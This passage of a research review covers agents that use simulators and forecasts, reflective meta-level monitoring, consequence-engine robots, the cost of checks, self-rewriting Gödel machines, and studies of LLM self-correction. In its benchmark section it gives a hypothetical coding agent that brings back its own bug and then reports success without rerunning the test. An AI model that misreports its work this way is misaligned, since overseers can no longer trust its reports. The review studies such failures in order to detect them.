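Qian and colleagues divide the failures into three kinds. Some agents simulated the wrong thing. They tended to use the simulator to confirm a single guess, as if the delivery robot simulated only the short route and not the long one. The paper recommends simulating several candidates and comparing them, as a planner does. A simulation can also be the wrong tool. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* gives the example of a driver about to change lanes. A simulator may produce futures in which the blind spot is empty, but the driver still needs to look.

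Other agents misread the result, most often on the image questions, where an agent would send a vague request, get back an ambiguous video and draw the wrong conclusion. Some of these mistakes were partly due to Wan2.1, whose frames sometimes contained errors. In the agentic tasks the images were correct, but the agent still had to work out from them where it would end up.

In the agentic tasks, agents most often ran into trouble after the prediction, when they got stuck in loops or kept revising a plan without carrying it out. Episodes with more simulator calls succeeded less often, though a hard puzzle could cause both the extra calls and the failure. The instructions may also have contributed, because they described the simulator as "predictive, not authoritative" even when it was an exact copy.

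This division is less well supported than the success rates. The researchers examined 60 cases by hand to define their categories, then had GPT-4o label the rest by comparing each agent's episodes with and without the simulator. GPT-4o's label for the main cause matched theirs in 82% of the 60 cases. But it had to assign a cause to every change in outcome, and some of those changes were probably due to chance.

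All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, and later ones may handle a simulator better. Claude Opus 4.8 did better in Schema with a program that predicted results than with notes in prose, but Schema's software also checked each prediction for it. A 2026 model can therefore benefit from a simulator when software checks the predictions, but this result doesn't show whether the model would use one well by choice.

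### Training an agent to write forecasts

Qian and colleagues suggest fixing this through training that rewards useful calls and penalizes repeated ones. Most work so far instead trains the agent to make predictions itself. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a language model to write a forecast before each action. The forecast contains a rough plan of the next steps, what the agent still needs to find out, a few keywords and a percentage chance of success.

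The researchers first fine-tuned a model on examples of such forecasts. The model wrote forecasts in the right format 99.86% of the time, but its average score on seven sets of search questions was 37.4, compared with 38.2 for ordinary training. In one example, it forecast with 100% confidence that it would run a search and that the search would give the answer. They call this the *format-capability gap*.

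Their solution has three stages:

1. Before fine-tuning, they train the model on a very large collection of recorded agent episodes, with forecasts inserted at random steps. Another language model writes these forecasts after seeing how the episode really continued, but has to use placeholders such as "a candidate name" so as not to give away the answer.
2. They fine-tune the model to write forecasts in a fixed format.
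3. They use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, keywords that match what happens later, and accurate confidence.

The reward for confidence is

R = I − (q − I)²

where q is the chance of success that the agent stated, and I is 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An agent that states 90% receives 0.99 if it succeeds and −0.81 if it fails. If it states 60%, it receives 0.84 or −0.36, so overconfidence is expensive. The agent's actions also earn a small reward in proportion to the stated confidence, which makes this accuracy important.

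The researchers compared several versions of one small model with 2 billion parameters. The mathematics scores are averages over 30 attempts at each problem from three years of the AIME, an American school competition. All versions in the table had reinforcement learning:

| Training | Search | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.1 | 28.0 |
| Forecasts from fine-tuning onward | 47.0 | 28.0 |
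| Predicting next states (the "early experience" method below) | 48.4 | 28.6 |
| Forecasts in the first stage only | 45.2 | 27.8 |
| Forecasts in the first two stages, ordinary rewards | 49.1 | 28.4 |
| All three stages | 50.6 | 29.5 |

The model that was given forecasts only in the first stage, and didn't write them afterwards, did slightly worse than the ordinary model. So the gain seems to come from writing a forecast before acting, and from having learned beforehand what a good forecast contains. The gains are modest, especially in mathematics, and the large-scale first stage has been tried on only this one model.

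An agent can also easily earn the keyword reward with words such as "search results" and "answer", which fit almost any episode. Removing this reward lowered the score on search by half a point. Better scores don't show that the agent acts on its forecasts. Researchers could test this by replacing a forecast with one that favours a different action, much as Okcu and colleagues transplanted reasoning from one decision to another.

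### Learning from the results of its own actions

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness of *imitation learning*, which trains an agent to copy an expert's actions. An agent that has seen only successful flight bookings has never seen what happens after it enters an invalid date. At each step of an expert's demonstration, the researchers have the agent propose several other actions, carry them out, and record what follows. This requires no rewards, because the agent can learn from the results themselves, such as an error message.

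In the first of their two methods, *implicit world modeling*, the agent learns to predict each recorded result s′ from the state s and the action a:

L = −Σ ln p(s′ | s, a)

The model then learns to copy the expert as usual. It uses the same weights for both tasks, so what it learns about consequences can influence its choice of action. In the other method, the model compares the results of its own action with the results of the expert's and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. It then trains on the explanation and the expert's action together.

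Both methods beat imitation learning for all three small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on all eight benchmarks. Predicting results added from 0.9 points on search questions to 18.4 points on a simulated online shop. Explanations helped most with travel planning, where one model rose from 17.2% to 32.2%. The explanations helped only when they drew on observed results. When a model explained the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to, its success in the online shop fell from 47.3% to 25.0%, whereas explanations based on results raised it to 58.2%.

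A later team found much less benefit from the prediction method. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports 83.1% for the prediction method and 82.5% for imitation learning on ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks. On a customer-service benchmark, the scores were 43.3% and 43.7%. Some of the original gain may reflect a weak baseline, since the later team's imitation learning reached 84.9% on familiar ALFWorld tasks, compared with 78.1% for the same model in the original paper.

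The later paper blames the training objective, which rewards the model for reproducing the exact wording of the next state. Its own method rewards a prediction for having the right meaning. The model reasons about an action and predicts what will follow. A separate model turns the prediction ŝ and the real result s′ into vectors, E(ŝ) and E(s′), and the reward is

r = 1 if 1 − cos(E(ŝ), E(s′)) < τ, and 0 otherwise

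where τ is the largest difference that still counts as a match. The agent collects the data itself, without an expert. It then trains on the task with ordinary rewards for success.

| Training | ALFWorld | Customer service |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Predicting exact wording | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| Predicting meaning | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Task rewards only | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Predicting meaning, then task rewards | 87.9% | 43.7% |

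A control trained on the same data but rewarded only for correct formatting reached 15.1% and 32.2%, so practice with the format explains little of the improvement. After training on meaning, the agent's share of invalid tool calls fell from 24.9% to 8.8%.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?*, repeated the ALFWorld experiment. Adding prediction training raised the success rate on unfamiliar tasks from 71.9% with task rewards alone to 81.8%. The two teams appear to overlap, so this isn't a fully independent check. The researchers also compared how each stage of training changed the model's weights. Both sets of changes respond to much the same input features but alter the output in almost unrelated directions. Performance didn't fall when the researchers removed the part of the task-training changes that lay along the 500 main output directions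 of the prediction-training changes. Prediction training therefore seems to add something of its own, beyond giving task training a head start.

None of these results shows that the agent makes a prediction when it acts. It may only have learned which actions tend to fail, which is useful as long as the environment stays the same. The revaluation test would also help distinguish these two possibilities. Researchers would change one fact after training and check whether the agent's predictions and its first action both change.

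### Finding the fault

When an agent with a simulator fails, its success rate alone doesn't identify the cause. Testers should first run the agent several times with the simulator hidden, to learn how much its results vary by chance. They should also give simulated turns their own limit. Then they can check each link separately:

1. **The simulator.** Replace it with an exact copy of the environment, or compare its predictions with real results for the actions that the agent considers. If the exact copy raises success, the simulator was at fault. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) gives an example from Diplomacy, a board game in which all players move at once. Choosing among candidate moves with a language model as the simulator helped when the model knew every player's orders, and hardly at all when it didn't.
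2. **The call.** Check whether the agent simulated the action that would have worked, and whether it did so before any step it couldn't undo. Then run the useful simulations for it and put the results in its record. If it now succeeds, it had been asking for the wrong simulations, or for none.
3. **The interpretation.** Ask the agent what the prediction shows before it acts, and compare its answer with the simulator's own state. If it gets this wrong from images but right from a written description, the problem is in reading the images.
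4. **The action.** Where the agent has read the prediction correctly, swap in a prediction that favours a different action. If the agent's choice stays the same, it is ignoring the simulator. A model can know that a move is bad and make it anyway, so a correct answer at step 3 doesn't settle this. As a further check, let a program carry out whichever simulated action scored best. If that raises success, the designer may do better to leave the final choice to the program.

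## Adding a level that monitors the system's own reasoning

Some of the agents that Qian and colleagues tested got stuck in loops, or kept revising a plan without carrying it out. Those systems had no component for detecting this. A designer can add a second process that observes how the first one is working on the task and can change what it does.

### Monitoring goes up, control comes down

The usual description of this design comes from the psychology of memory. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) wanted to explain how people manage their own learning, such as how a student decides when to stop studying for an exam. They split thinking into an *object level*, which works on the task, and a *meta level*, which watches and adjusts that work. *Monitoring* gives the meta level information about the object level, and *control* lets it change what the object level does by starting, continuing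 or stopping an action.

Suppose the delivery robot's planner keeps comparing the same two routes. The meta level could detect through monitoring that the planner has compared them 40 times, then use control to make it stop and choose the better one.

A system can have either monitoring or control without the other. A timer that cuts off the planner after one second controls it without monitoring it. Nelson and Narens call a mechanism "spylike" if it has information about a system but no control over it. The model-free robot with a printer was spylike because its accurate printouts had no effect on its route.

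Nelson and Narens also require the meta level to contain a model of the object level, citing Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem. That theorem proves much less than its slogan, so the requirement is better read as sensible engineering than as a mathematical necessity, since a meta level without a model of how the planner works could not easily choose a helpful change.

Monitoring can be inaccurate and still drive behaviour. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, students had to study each item until they were sure they would remember it, but they later recalled only 49% of the items. The score doesn't show whether the students felt sure too early or stopped while still unsure. One likely source of error is that people who judge their learning straight after studying rely partly on short-term memory, which is a poor guide to what they will remember next week. Early results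 suggested that a brief delay makes the judgement more accurate. A robot that measures its battery's voltage just after unplugging from the charger has a similar problem, because the voltage is briefly higher than it will be in use.

### Reflective Lisp, PRS, BDI agents and Soar

Parts of the two-level design already existed in software. In *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages Volume I*, Smith (1982) showed how to build a system that reasons "effectively and consequentially" about its own inferences, so that its conclusions change what it does next. His example was 3-LISP, a version of the programming language Lisp.

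An ordinary Lisp program can't inspect its *interpreter*, the program that carries out its instructions one by one. In 3-LISP the interpreter is itself a 3-LISP program, which runs on another interpreter, and so on up an endless tower. According to *3-lisp*, a web page about the language, a reflective procedure runs one level above the code that calls it. It receives the interrupted computation as data: the expression, the values of its variables and the steps still to come. It can inspect, change or discard any of these. A real computer can run the tower because the higher levels all behave in the same standard way until a program reflects, so the computer only has to build a level when a program needs it.

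*The Mystery of the Tower Revealed* (Wand and Friedman, 1988) describes reflective programs as having knowledge of their own text and of the context in which they run. This lets a 3-LISP program read and change all of its own workings. But the language does not represent what the interrupted code was meant to achieve. A reflective procedure could find that a route search had called itself 40 times, but the programmer would have to supply the rule that 40 is too many.

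The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky described in 1987, puts such rules in the agent. Each procedure in its library specifies a goal and the conditions under which the procedure applies. When several procedures apply, higher-level procedures can select among them. If the delivery robot could either drive its usual route or call the operator, a higher-level procedure might select the call whenever the map is more than a day old.

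*Belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agents, which grew out of PRS, keep separate records of what they take to be true, what they want, and which plans they have committed to. Commitment saves effort, because an agent that reconsiders everything after each step gets little else done. In 1991 David Kinny and Georgeff tested how much commitment is best in a simulated grid world. When the world changed slowly, agents that finished a plan before reconsidering did better than agents that reconsidered often, but the reverse was true when it changed fast.

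Lewis and Sarkadi classify the way PRS and BDI systems choose among plans as deliberation, not full reflection. They cite a survey of BDI agents that found only one paper with any reflection in it.

Soar, a general architecture that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began in the early 1980s, reflects when it gets stuck. Its rules propose possible steps and preferences among them. If the preferences don't settle the choice, Soar registers an *impasse* and sets a goal of resolving it. It can use everything it knows to do this. If two routes tie, for instance, it can simulate both. It then stores the answer as a new rule, so the same tie won't stop it again. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) count this as meta-level control in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*. The monitoring is narrow, though, because Soar detects impasses but not mistakes. If its rules clearly prefer the short route, no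 impasse occurs even when the route is blocked by a fallen tree that its rules don't account for.

### Lewis and Sarkadi's reflective agent

Lewis and Sarkadi combine two existing designs. One is the learning agent from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook. Its performance element picks actions, a critic judges the results against a fixed standard, a learning element uses the judgements to improve the performance element, and a problem generator suggests things to try. The agent gets feedback on its actions, but none of these parts represents the agent itself.

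The other design is the Learn-Reason-Act-Model loop, which Samuel Kounev and colleagues published in 2017 for self-adapting computer systems. Such a system learns models of itself and its surroundings from ongoing observations, reasons with those models, and can act on its conclusions. The loop does not specify where ordinary actions come from, and the textbook agent supplies that part.

Lewis and Sarkadi therefore place the loop on top of the textbook agent as a separate reflective layer. This layer can stop an action before it reaches the motors, change what the critic rewards, or change how the learning element learns. They sort reflective agents into four tiers, each adding abilities to the one before, and list eight flows of information between the parts.

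The delivery robot illustrates one flow from each tier. The tree has blocked the short route, so the planner proposes the seven-step route. In the self-model the robot's designer supplied, a full charge lasts six steps.

1. **Block an action** (actuators → reflective reasoning → actuators). Before the motors start, the reflective layer simulates the trip, predicts that the robot will stop one step short, and blocks it. It then requests another plan.
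2. **Learn reflective models** (sensors → reflective learning → reflective models → reflective reasoning → critic). The battery ages, and on several trips it runs out after five steps. The reflective layer lowers the figure in the self-model to five, and the critic starts to mark down any plan longer than that.
3. **Propose alternatives** (actuators → reflective reasoning → critic → learning element → performance element → actuators). The reflective layer uses the fact that it blocked the trip. It suggests recharging halfway, passing the parcel to another robot, or leaving it at the depot and informing the customer. The robot tries these out, and the learning element adjusts the policy so that it stops proposing trips that the layer will block.
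4. **Re-represent a model** (reflective reasoning → reflective models → reflective reasoning). The reflective layer finds that the trips that ended after five steps each had three uphill steps and two flat ones. It replaces the count of steps with a count of energy, two units for an uphill step and one for a flat one, which puts the battery's capacity at 8 units. The long route is flat and needs only 7.

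The robot had therefore been refusing a trip it could have completed. A veto is only as reliable as the self-model it is based on, so more checking with the same model would have repeated the mistake.

The reflective layer can change the system's behaviour without retraining the policy underneath. If the town bans robots from a street outside a school, the layer can enforce the ban on the next trip. Lewis and Sarkadi also expect a separate layer to be easier to build and analyse, and they cite a controlled experiment with self-adapting software in support.

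Lewis and Sarkadi's proposal is conceptual, with no working system or experiment, and they say that reflective AI will be "no silver bullet". They leave open how an agent could learn readable models of itself while running, how to write down social norms that people interpret differently, and how to build a new kind of simulation when the agent needs one. The paper also gives no algorithm that would find the move from steps to energy.

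Lewis and Sarkadi also conclude that standard neural networks have no capacity for reflection, since diagrams of them show no loop in which the network refers to itself. That inference is weak, because the diagram of the Sokoban network contained no planner either, yet training produced something that worked like one. Researchers have to test trained networks to find out whether training also produces self-monitoring.

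### Robots that simulate their own actions

Small robots have already implemented the lowest tier, which blocks harmful actions. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a robot a *consequence engine*, which simulates each possible next action and passes its evaluations to the component that selects one. The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, which can drive the robot without it. *Experiments in artificial culture* describes the engine's three components: a model of the world, a model of the robot, and an exact copy of the robot's controller.

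The engine repeats its whole cycle every half second. Its simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate about 300 seconds of movement in each cycle, or 30 actions lasting 10 seconds each.

Winfield and colleagues explain the selection rule with a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole. The engine rates each predicted outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
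|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot and person collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is least dangerous for the person, which here is the collision. The rule ignores how much safer that action is for the person, so taken literally, it would make the robot drive into the hole to lower the person's danger from 4 to 3.

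The team tested this with small wheeled robots and a virtual hole. When the robot with the engine was alone, it avoided the hole in every run. The team then added a second robot to stand in for the person. This robot couldn't detect the hole and drove straight at it, but it turned away from obstacles. In every run, the first robot left its own path and got in the way, which made the second robot turn aside.

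In the third test, two stand-ins headed for the hole at about the same time. In 33 runs, the robot saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. Winfield (2014) uses the videos to explain the 14 failures in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*. The robot had time to save one stand-in, but it would start towards one, detect the danger to the other, and change direction until it was too late to save either. A later review, *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018), reports the same behaviour in three of five trials with humanoid robots and calls the robot "pathologically indecisive".

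Better predictions wouldn't necessarily have helped, because each change of direction could look reasonable when the robot made it. The engine simulated the robot's movements but kept no record of its own decisions, so the system didn't detect that it kept reversing them. A monitor one level up could have counted the reversals and made the robot finish the rescue it had begun, much as Kinny and Georgeff's committed agents finished their plans.

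Winfield also describes a safety test in which a robot had to travel down a corridor among five others. In 54 runs with real robots, a robot that reacted only to nearby obstacles spent 25% of its time with another robot inside its safety distance. The consequence engine reduced this to 2%, but the trip took about 60% longer. When two robots with consequence engines approached each other, they passed smoothly in four of five runs. In the other run, both turned the same way because each engine had predicted that the other robot would go straight.

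These conditions made prediction easy. An external tracking system supplied every robot's position, programmers had built the simulated world in advance, and the engine had correct information about how the other robots would behave. People are much harder to simulate. The engine also works the same way whatever its rule is for, and Winfield reports that it was "surprisingly easy" to turn the ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one.

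### Scoring monitoring separately from success

A count of rescues does not distinguish between good prediction, good monitoring and luck. Most benchmarks for language-model agents have the same problem because they record only whether the agent completed the task. Upreti and colleagues propose scoring five properties of the agent's whole run, each from 0 to 1. Four cover how well the agent uses its context, memory, tools and plans. The fifth, *metacognitive monitoring*, covers whether the agent tracks its own reasoning and uses what it finds to regulate the run.

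In the proposed tests for monitoring, testers would mix in unsolvable problems, vary the difficulty, and have the agent predict its score on tasks it hasn't seen. An agent that monitors itself well should be less confident on harder problems, use more computation on them, and detect its failures without being prompted. Upreti and colleagues argue that current agents mostly lack a layer that does this monitoring. In their view, agents that reflect on an answer and retry usually revise only that answer and don't regulate the rest of the run.

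A coding agent that has to repair a test illustrates the failures. It correctly changes a "less than" sign to "less than or equal to", reruns the test and gets a different error. While fixing that error, it overwrites its earlier edit and brings back the original mistake. It then reports success without rerunning the test. Each call to the language model could look reasonable by itself, and a benchmark would record only that the task failed.

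Upreti and colleagues cite MIRROR, a benchmark that tested 16 current models from eight laboratories. The models had some information about their own reliability but often failed to use it when choosing actions, which is Nelson and Narens's case of monitoring without control.

That result is also a reason to change the score suggested by Upreti and colleagues, which could combine how accurate an agent's confidence is with how well it matches its effort to the difficulty. If a benchmark averaged the two, a spylike agent with perfect confidence estimates and no control over its effort would score 0.5, and so would an agent that was mediocre at both. Reporting the two numbers separately would be more useful, because the spylike agent needs a connection between its monitor and its actions, while the mediocre one also needs a better monitor.

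Upreti and colleagues haven't run the benchmark, so they haven't tested their main prediction, that agents with equal success rates will have different profiles and fail in different ways once deployed. They also acknowledge that the five scores overlap. For example, they blame the coding agent's false report on its control flow and planning, but the report is equally a failure by the agent to detect its own error.

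### When a check is worth its cost

Reflection takes time and computation that the system could spend on the task. Eric Horvitz, and later Russell and Eric Wefald, worked out how to decide whether it pays by treating a computation as an action with a cost and an uncertain benefit:

value of a check = expected value of the best action after the check − value of the action the system would take now − cost of the check

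Suppose a check lowers utility by 0.03 and has a 10% chance of finding an action with 0.5 more utility. The average gain is 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.03 = 0.02, so the check is just worth making. At a 6% chance the average gain would be zero, and at 5% the check would lose 0.005 on average.

A check has value only if its result could change the action. The delivery robot gains nothing by measuring whether the long route is 7 steps or 7.2, since it would prefer the 4-step route either way. But checking whether a tree has closed the short route could change which route it takes. An unexpected tree adds 6 steps to the trip, so with a 10% chance of one, a reliable check saves 0.6 steps on average and is worth making if it takes less time than 0.6 steps.

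An unreliable monitor can wipe out the gain. Suppose it detects 90% of trees but also raises a false alarm on 20% of clear days, and each false alarm sends the robot on the long route for nothing, at a loss of 3 steps. The average saving is then

0.1 × 0.9 × 6 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.54 − 0.54 = 0

before counting the cost of the check. Obstacles are rare here, so most of the alarms are false, and the robot would do as well to switch the monitor off. If trees fell more often, the same monitor would be useful.

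Judging checks one at a time can also be a mistake, because the robot may skip two checks that are useful only together. Suppose a shortcut takes 2 steps if a gate and a footbridge are both open and 10 steps otherwise, and each has a 50% chance of being open. The usual route takes 4 steps. If the robot learns only that the gate is open, the shortcut still averages 6 steps, so it keeps to the usual route. The same is true of the footbridge, so neither check is useful alone. Making both checks has a 25% chance of saving 2 steps, for an average gain of half a step.

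Calculating whether a check is worthwhile also takes computation, and a system that first had to decide whether to do each such calculation would never start. In practice, the meta level needs an estimate that takes little computation, such as one based on how often similar checks have changed the plan. It should also account for how the world changes while the system reasons. Winfield's robot had enough computing power to reconsider every half second, but it lost time with each change of direction.

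### What a system can prove about itself

The strictest kind of reflection would accept a change to the system only with a proof that the change helps. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a system, the *Gödel machine*, in 2003. It runs an ordinary problem-solving program alongside a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its environment, its goal and all of its own code, including the proof searcher. The machine replaces any part of that code only when it has proved that

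expected reward after switching now > expected reward from continuing to search

The value of continuing to search includes the chance of finding an even better rewrite later. If the machine proves that rewriting now is better than continuing to search, then according to its axioms no delay would be worthwhile, which is why Schmidhuber calls the rewrite globally optimal.

The guarantee covers only the changes that the machine makes. If the axioms misdescribe the environment, a proven improvement can make things worse. The search for a proof may take longer than the improvement would save. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, so the machine may be unable to justify some helpful rewrites. It also can't adopt a rewrite based on good test results unless the axioms allow it to turn them into a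 proof about expected reward. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 drops the proof requirement and judges rewrites of its own code by how well the new version does on coding tasks.

A further limit applies when a system reasons about its own future proofs. Let T be a consistent set of axioms that includes arithmetic, and let □P mean "T proves P". *Löb's theorem*, which Martin Löb published in 1955, states that

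if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P

It seems harmless for T to assert that whatever it proves is true. But by this theorem, T can prove "if I prove P, then P is true" only for statements P that it can prove anyway. The argument is short:

1. Assume that T proves □P → P.
2. Gödel's method of self-reference gives a sentence L that T can show to be equivalent to □L → P. In words, L says "if T proves L, then P".
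3. If T proves L, then T proves □L → P. It also proves □L, because it can check its own proof of L. Together these give a proof of P. T can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □P.
4. Steps 1 and 3 together give □L → P, which is equivalent to L. So T has proved L.
5. Since T proves L, it also proves □L, and step 4 then gives P.

Suppose the delivery robot drives a route only if T proves that the route is safe, and its owner offers it new software that follows the same rule with the same axioms. To approve the software in advance, the robot would need to prove, for every route, that if T proves the route safe then it is safe. Löb's theorem implies that the robot can do this only for routes it can already prove safe. It therefore can't give general approval to a program that reasons exactly as it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the *Löbian obstacle* in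 2013. A Gödel machine faces the same obstacle when it evaluates a rewrite whose benefit depends on trusting the proofs the new version will find.

The obstacle applies to general proofs made in advance. A consequence engine avoids it by testing one action at a time without trying to prove that its simulator is right, though the simulator may be wrong. A system can also prove things about a weaker system. If the robot adds to T the axiom that everything T proves is true, it can approve software that uses only T. But each generation of software must then use weaker axioms than the generation that approved it, so a robot that starts with ten such axioms runs out after ten generations.

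Another way around the obstacle is to use probability instead of proof. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a *logical inductor*, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. They proved that in the long run it comes to trust its future estimates, in a precise sense. Their algorithm needs far too much computation for a real robot.

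## Prompting and training language models to correct themselves

A single language model can operate at both of Nelson and Narens's levels. It writes an answer at the object level, then reviews it at the meta level and either keeps or changes it. This removes the need for a separate monitor, but the model has the same blind spots when it reviews an answer as when it writes one. Researchers first tried to get useful corrections through prompting, and later through training.

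### Drafting, criticising and retrying

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used one model M, three prompts and no training. For a task x, the loop is:

1. Draft an answer: y₀ = M(p_draft, x).
2. Criticise the latest answer: c_t = M(p_criticise, x, y_t).
3. Stop if the criticism finds nothing to change, or after four rounds.
4. Revise, with all earlier drafts and criticisms in view: y_{t+1} = M(p_revise, x, y₀, c₀, …, y_t, c_t). Then return to step 2.

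In one example, the model drafts a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time. It then criticizes the program as slow, suggests the formula n(n+1)/2, and revises the program to use it.

With GPT-4, the loop raised the preference score for dialogue replies from 25.4% to 74.6%, and the share of programs the model sped up from 27.3% to 36.0%. Accuracy on school mathematics barely changed, from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of its mathematics answers, although only about 75% were right, so at least three-quarters of the wrong answers must have received this feedback.

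*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) has an agent retry whole tasks. An *actor* makes an attempt and an *evaluator* scores it. If the attempt fails, a *self-reflection* model writes a note about what went wrong and what to do differently. The actor reads the last few notes before it tries again.

In the household game ALFWorld, the evaluator could be a simple rule that stopped an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same result, or took more than 30 actions. Winfield's indecisive robot lacked this kind of monitor. With this rule, the ALFWorld agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials.

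For questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared each answer with the correct one. The agent never saw the correct answer, but it retried only the questions it had got wrong. The written notes did help, because adding them to a memory of the last attempt raised accuracy by 8 percentage points.

### What happened without the correct answers

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked how much of the reported improvement came from outside help. They use the term *intrinsic self-correction* for a model revising its answer with no new information. They ran up to two rounds of criticism and revision, first with a program that stopped as soon as an answer matched the correct one, and then with the model judging for itself when to stop.

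| Model and test | First answer | With correct answers | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The gains made with access to the correct answers are weak evidence of self-correction, because a program that stops whenever the model is right can never change a right answer to a wrong one. The common-sense test offers five options per question, so a model that guessed at random among the options it hadn't yet tried would fix half of its wrong answers in two rounds. That would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy to about 88%.

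Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was right. On the common-sense questions, the wrong options often looked relevant, and asking GPT-3.5 to look for problems may have pushed it towards one of them.

Huang and colleagues also found problems with other reported gains. In one method, several copies of a model debate an answer. With nine responses, debate scored 83.0% on school mathematics, while a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%. One *Self-Refine* task was to write text using 20 to 30 given words, but the drafting prompt didn't clearly tell the model to use all of them. When Huang and colleagues added that instruction, GPT-3.5's first draft covered 81.8% of the words, and self-correction lowered the figure to 75.1%.

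These models are now outdated, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Any newer method still needs to be compared with a clear first prompt and with a vote over the same number of answers.

### Fixing and spoiling

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. Reflection then fixes a share f of the 300 wrong answers and spoils a share s of the 700 right ones:

net gain = 300f − 700s

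If f is 10% and s is 5%, the model fixes 30 answers and spoils 35, so it ends up with 5 fewer right answers. For a model whose first answers are right with probability a, reflection raises accuracy only if

s < f (1 − a) / a

The better the model, the less spoiling it can afford. With f at 10%, the limits are:

| First answers right | Largest share of right answers it can spoil |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
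| 70% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% |

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, applied this accounting to 29 openly available models. Two of them each fixed 35% of their wrong answers, but one became more accurate overall and the other less. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 percentage points on school mathematics, even though it changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, because only 17.4% of its first answers were right. Llama-3.1-70B changed just 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones on yes-or-no reading questions but lost 1.1 points, because 89% of its first answers were already right.

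The large gain may also overstate how well the model corrects itself. Llama-3.1-8B normally solves most of these mathematics problems when it can write out its reasoning, so a first score of 17.4% suggests that the initial prompt or answer format held it back. If so, the second pass may have helped mainly by giving the model another chance to work the problem out. Huang and colleagues found this same weakness in earlier studies.

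A stronger model may also fix a smaller share of its errors, because it makes fewer easy ones. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7% of its errors, compared with 26.8% for GPT-3.5 and 29.1% for a Claude model. At that correction rate, the DeepSeek model would lose accuracy if it changed more than about 1.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. Three models are too few to establish a general rule.

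### Prompted self-correction in 2026

Prompted self-correction fails less consistently than it did in 2023, but it is still unreliable. In Zhang's study, revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task: 20 of 28 on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics, and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning.

The wording of the request matters too. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same first answers to the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. As instructions pushed harder for a change, the models corrected more wrong answers, but the number of right answers they spoiled rose faster.

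Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, got better results by choosing tasks where a second look might help. One was *satisfiability*, which asks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Such values can be very hard to find but are straightforward to check. With self-correction, scores rose from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 78.6% to 92.7% for DeepSeek V3.1, and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

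These gains are more convincing because Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected about 74% of its wrong answers without changing any right answers to wrong ones. A model that merely tried again would have gotten some of the right ones wrong, so Haiku seems to have checked the values.

The same model behaved very differently on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Its accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, even though it changed more than three-quarters of its right answers to wrong ones. It gained only because it had so few right answers to begin with, and the difference is small enough to be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about one point on these questions after changing 27% of its right answers to wrong ones.

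On a harder reasoning benchmark, self-correction helped more in the parts where the model could verify answers more easily (a rank correlation of 0.65). Other language models rated how verifiable the answers were, so the figure is only indicative. Stav and colleagues also didn't compare self-correction with voting over several fresh answers, so it is unclear whether self-correction was the best use of the extra computation outside satisfiability. The newest model in either study dates from early 2026, and later ones may do better.

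### Rewarding improvement over the first answer

Training might teach a model when to change its answer, even if prompting doesn't. A simple approach is to train the model to imitate examples in which a wrong answer precedes a right one. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues tried this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and found two problems.

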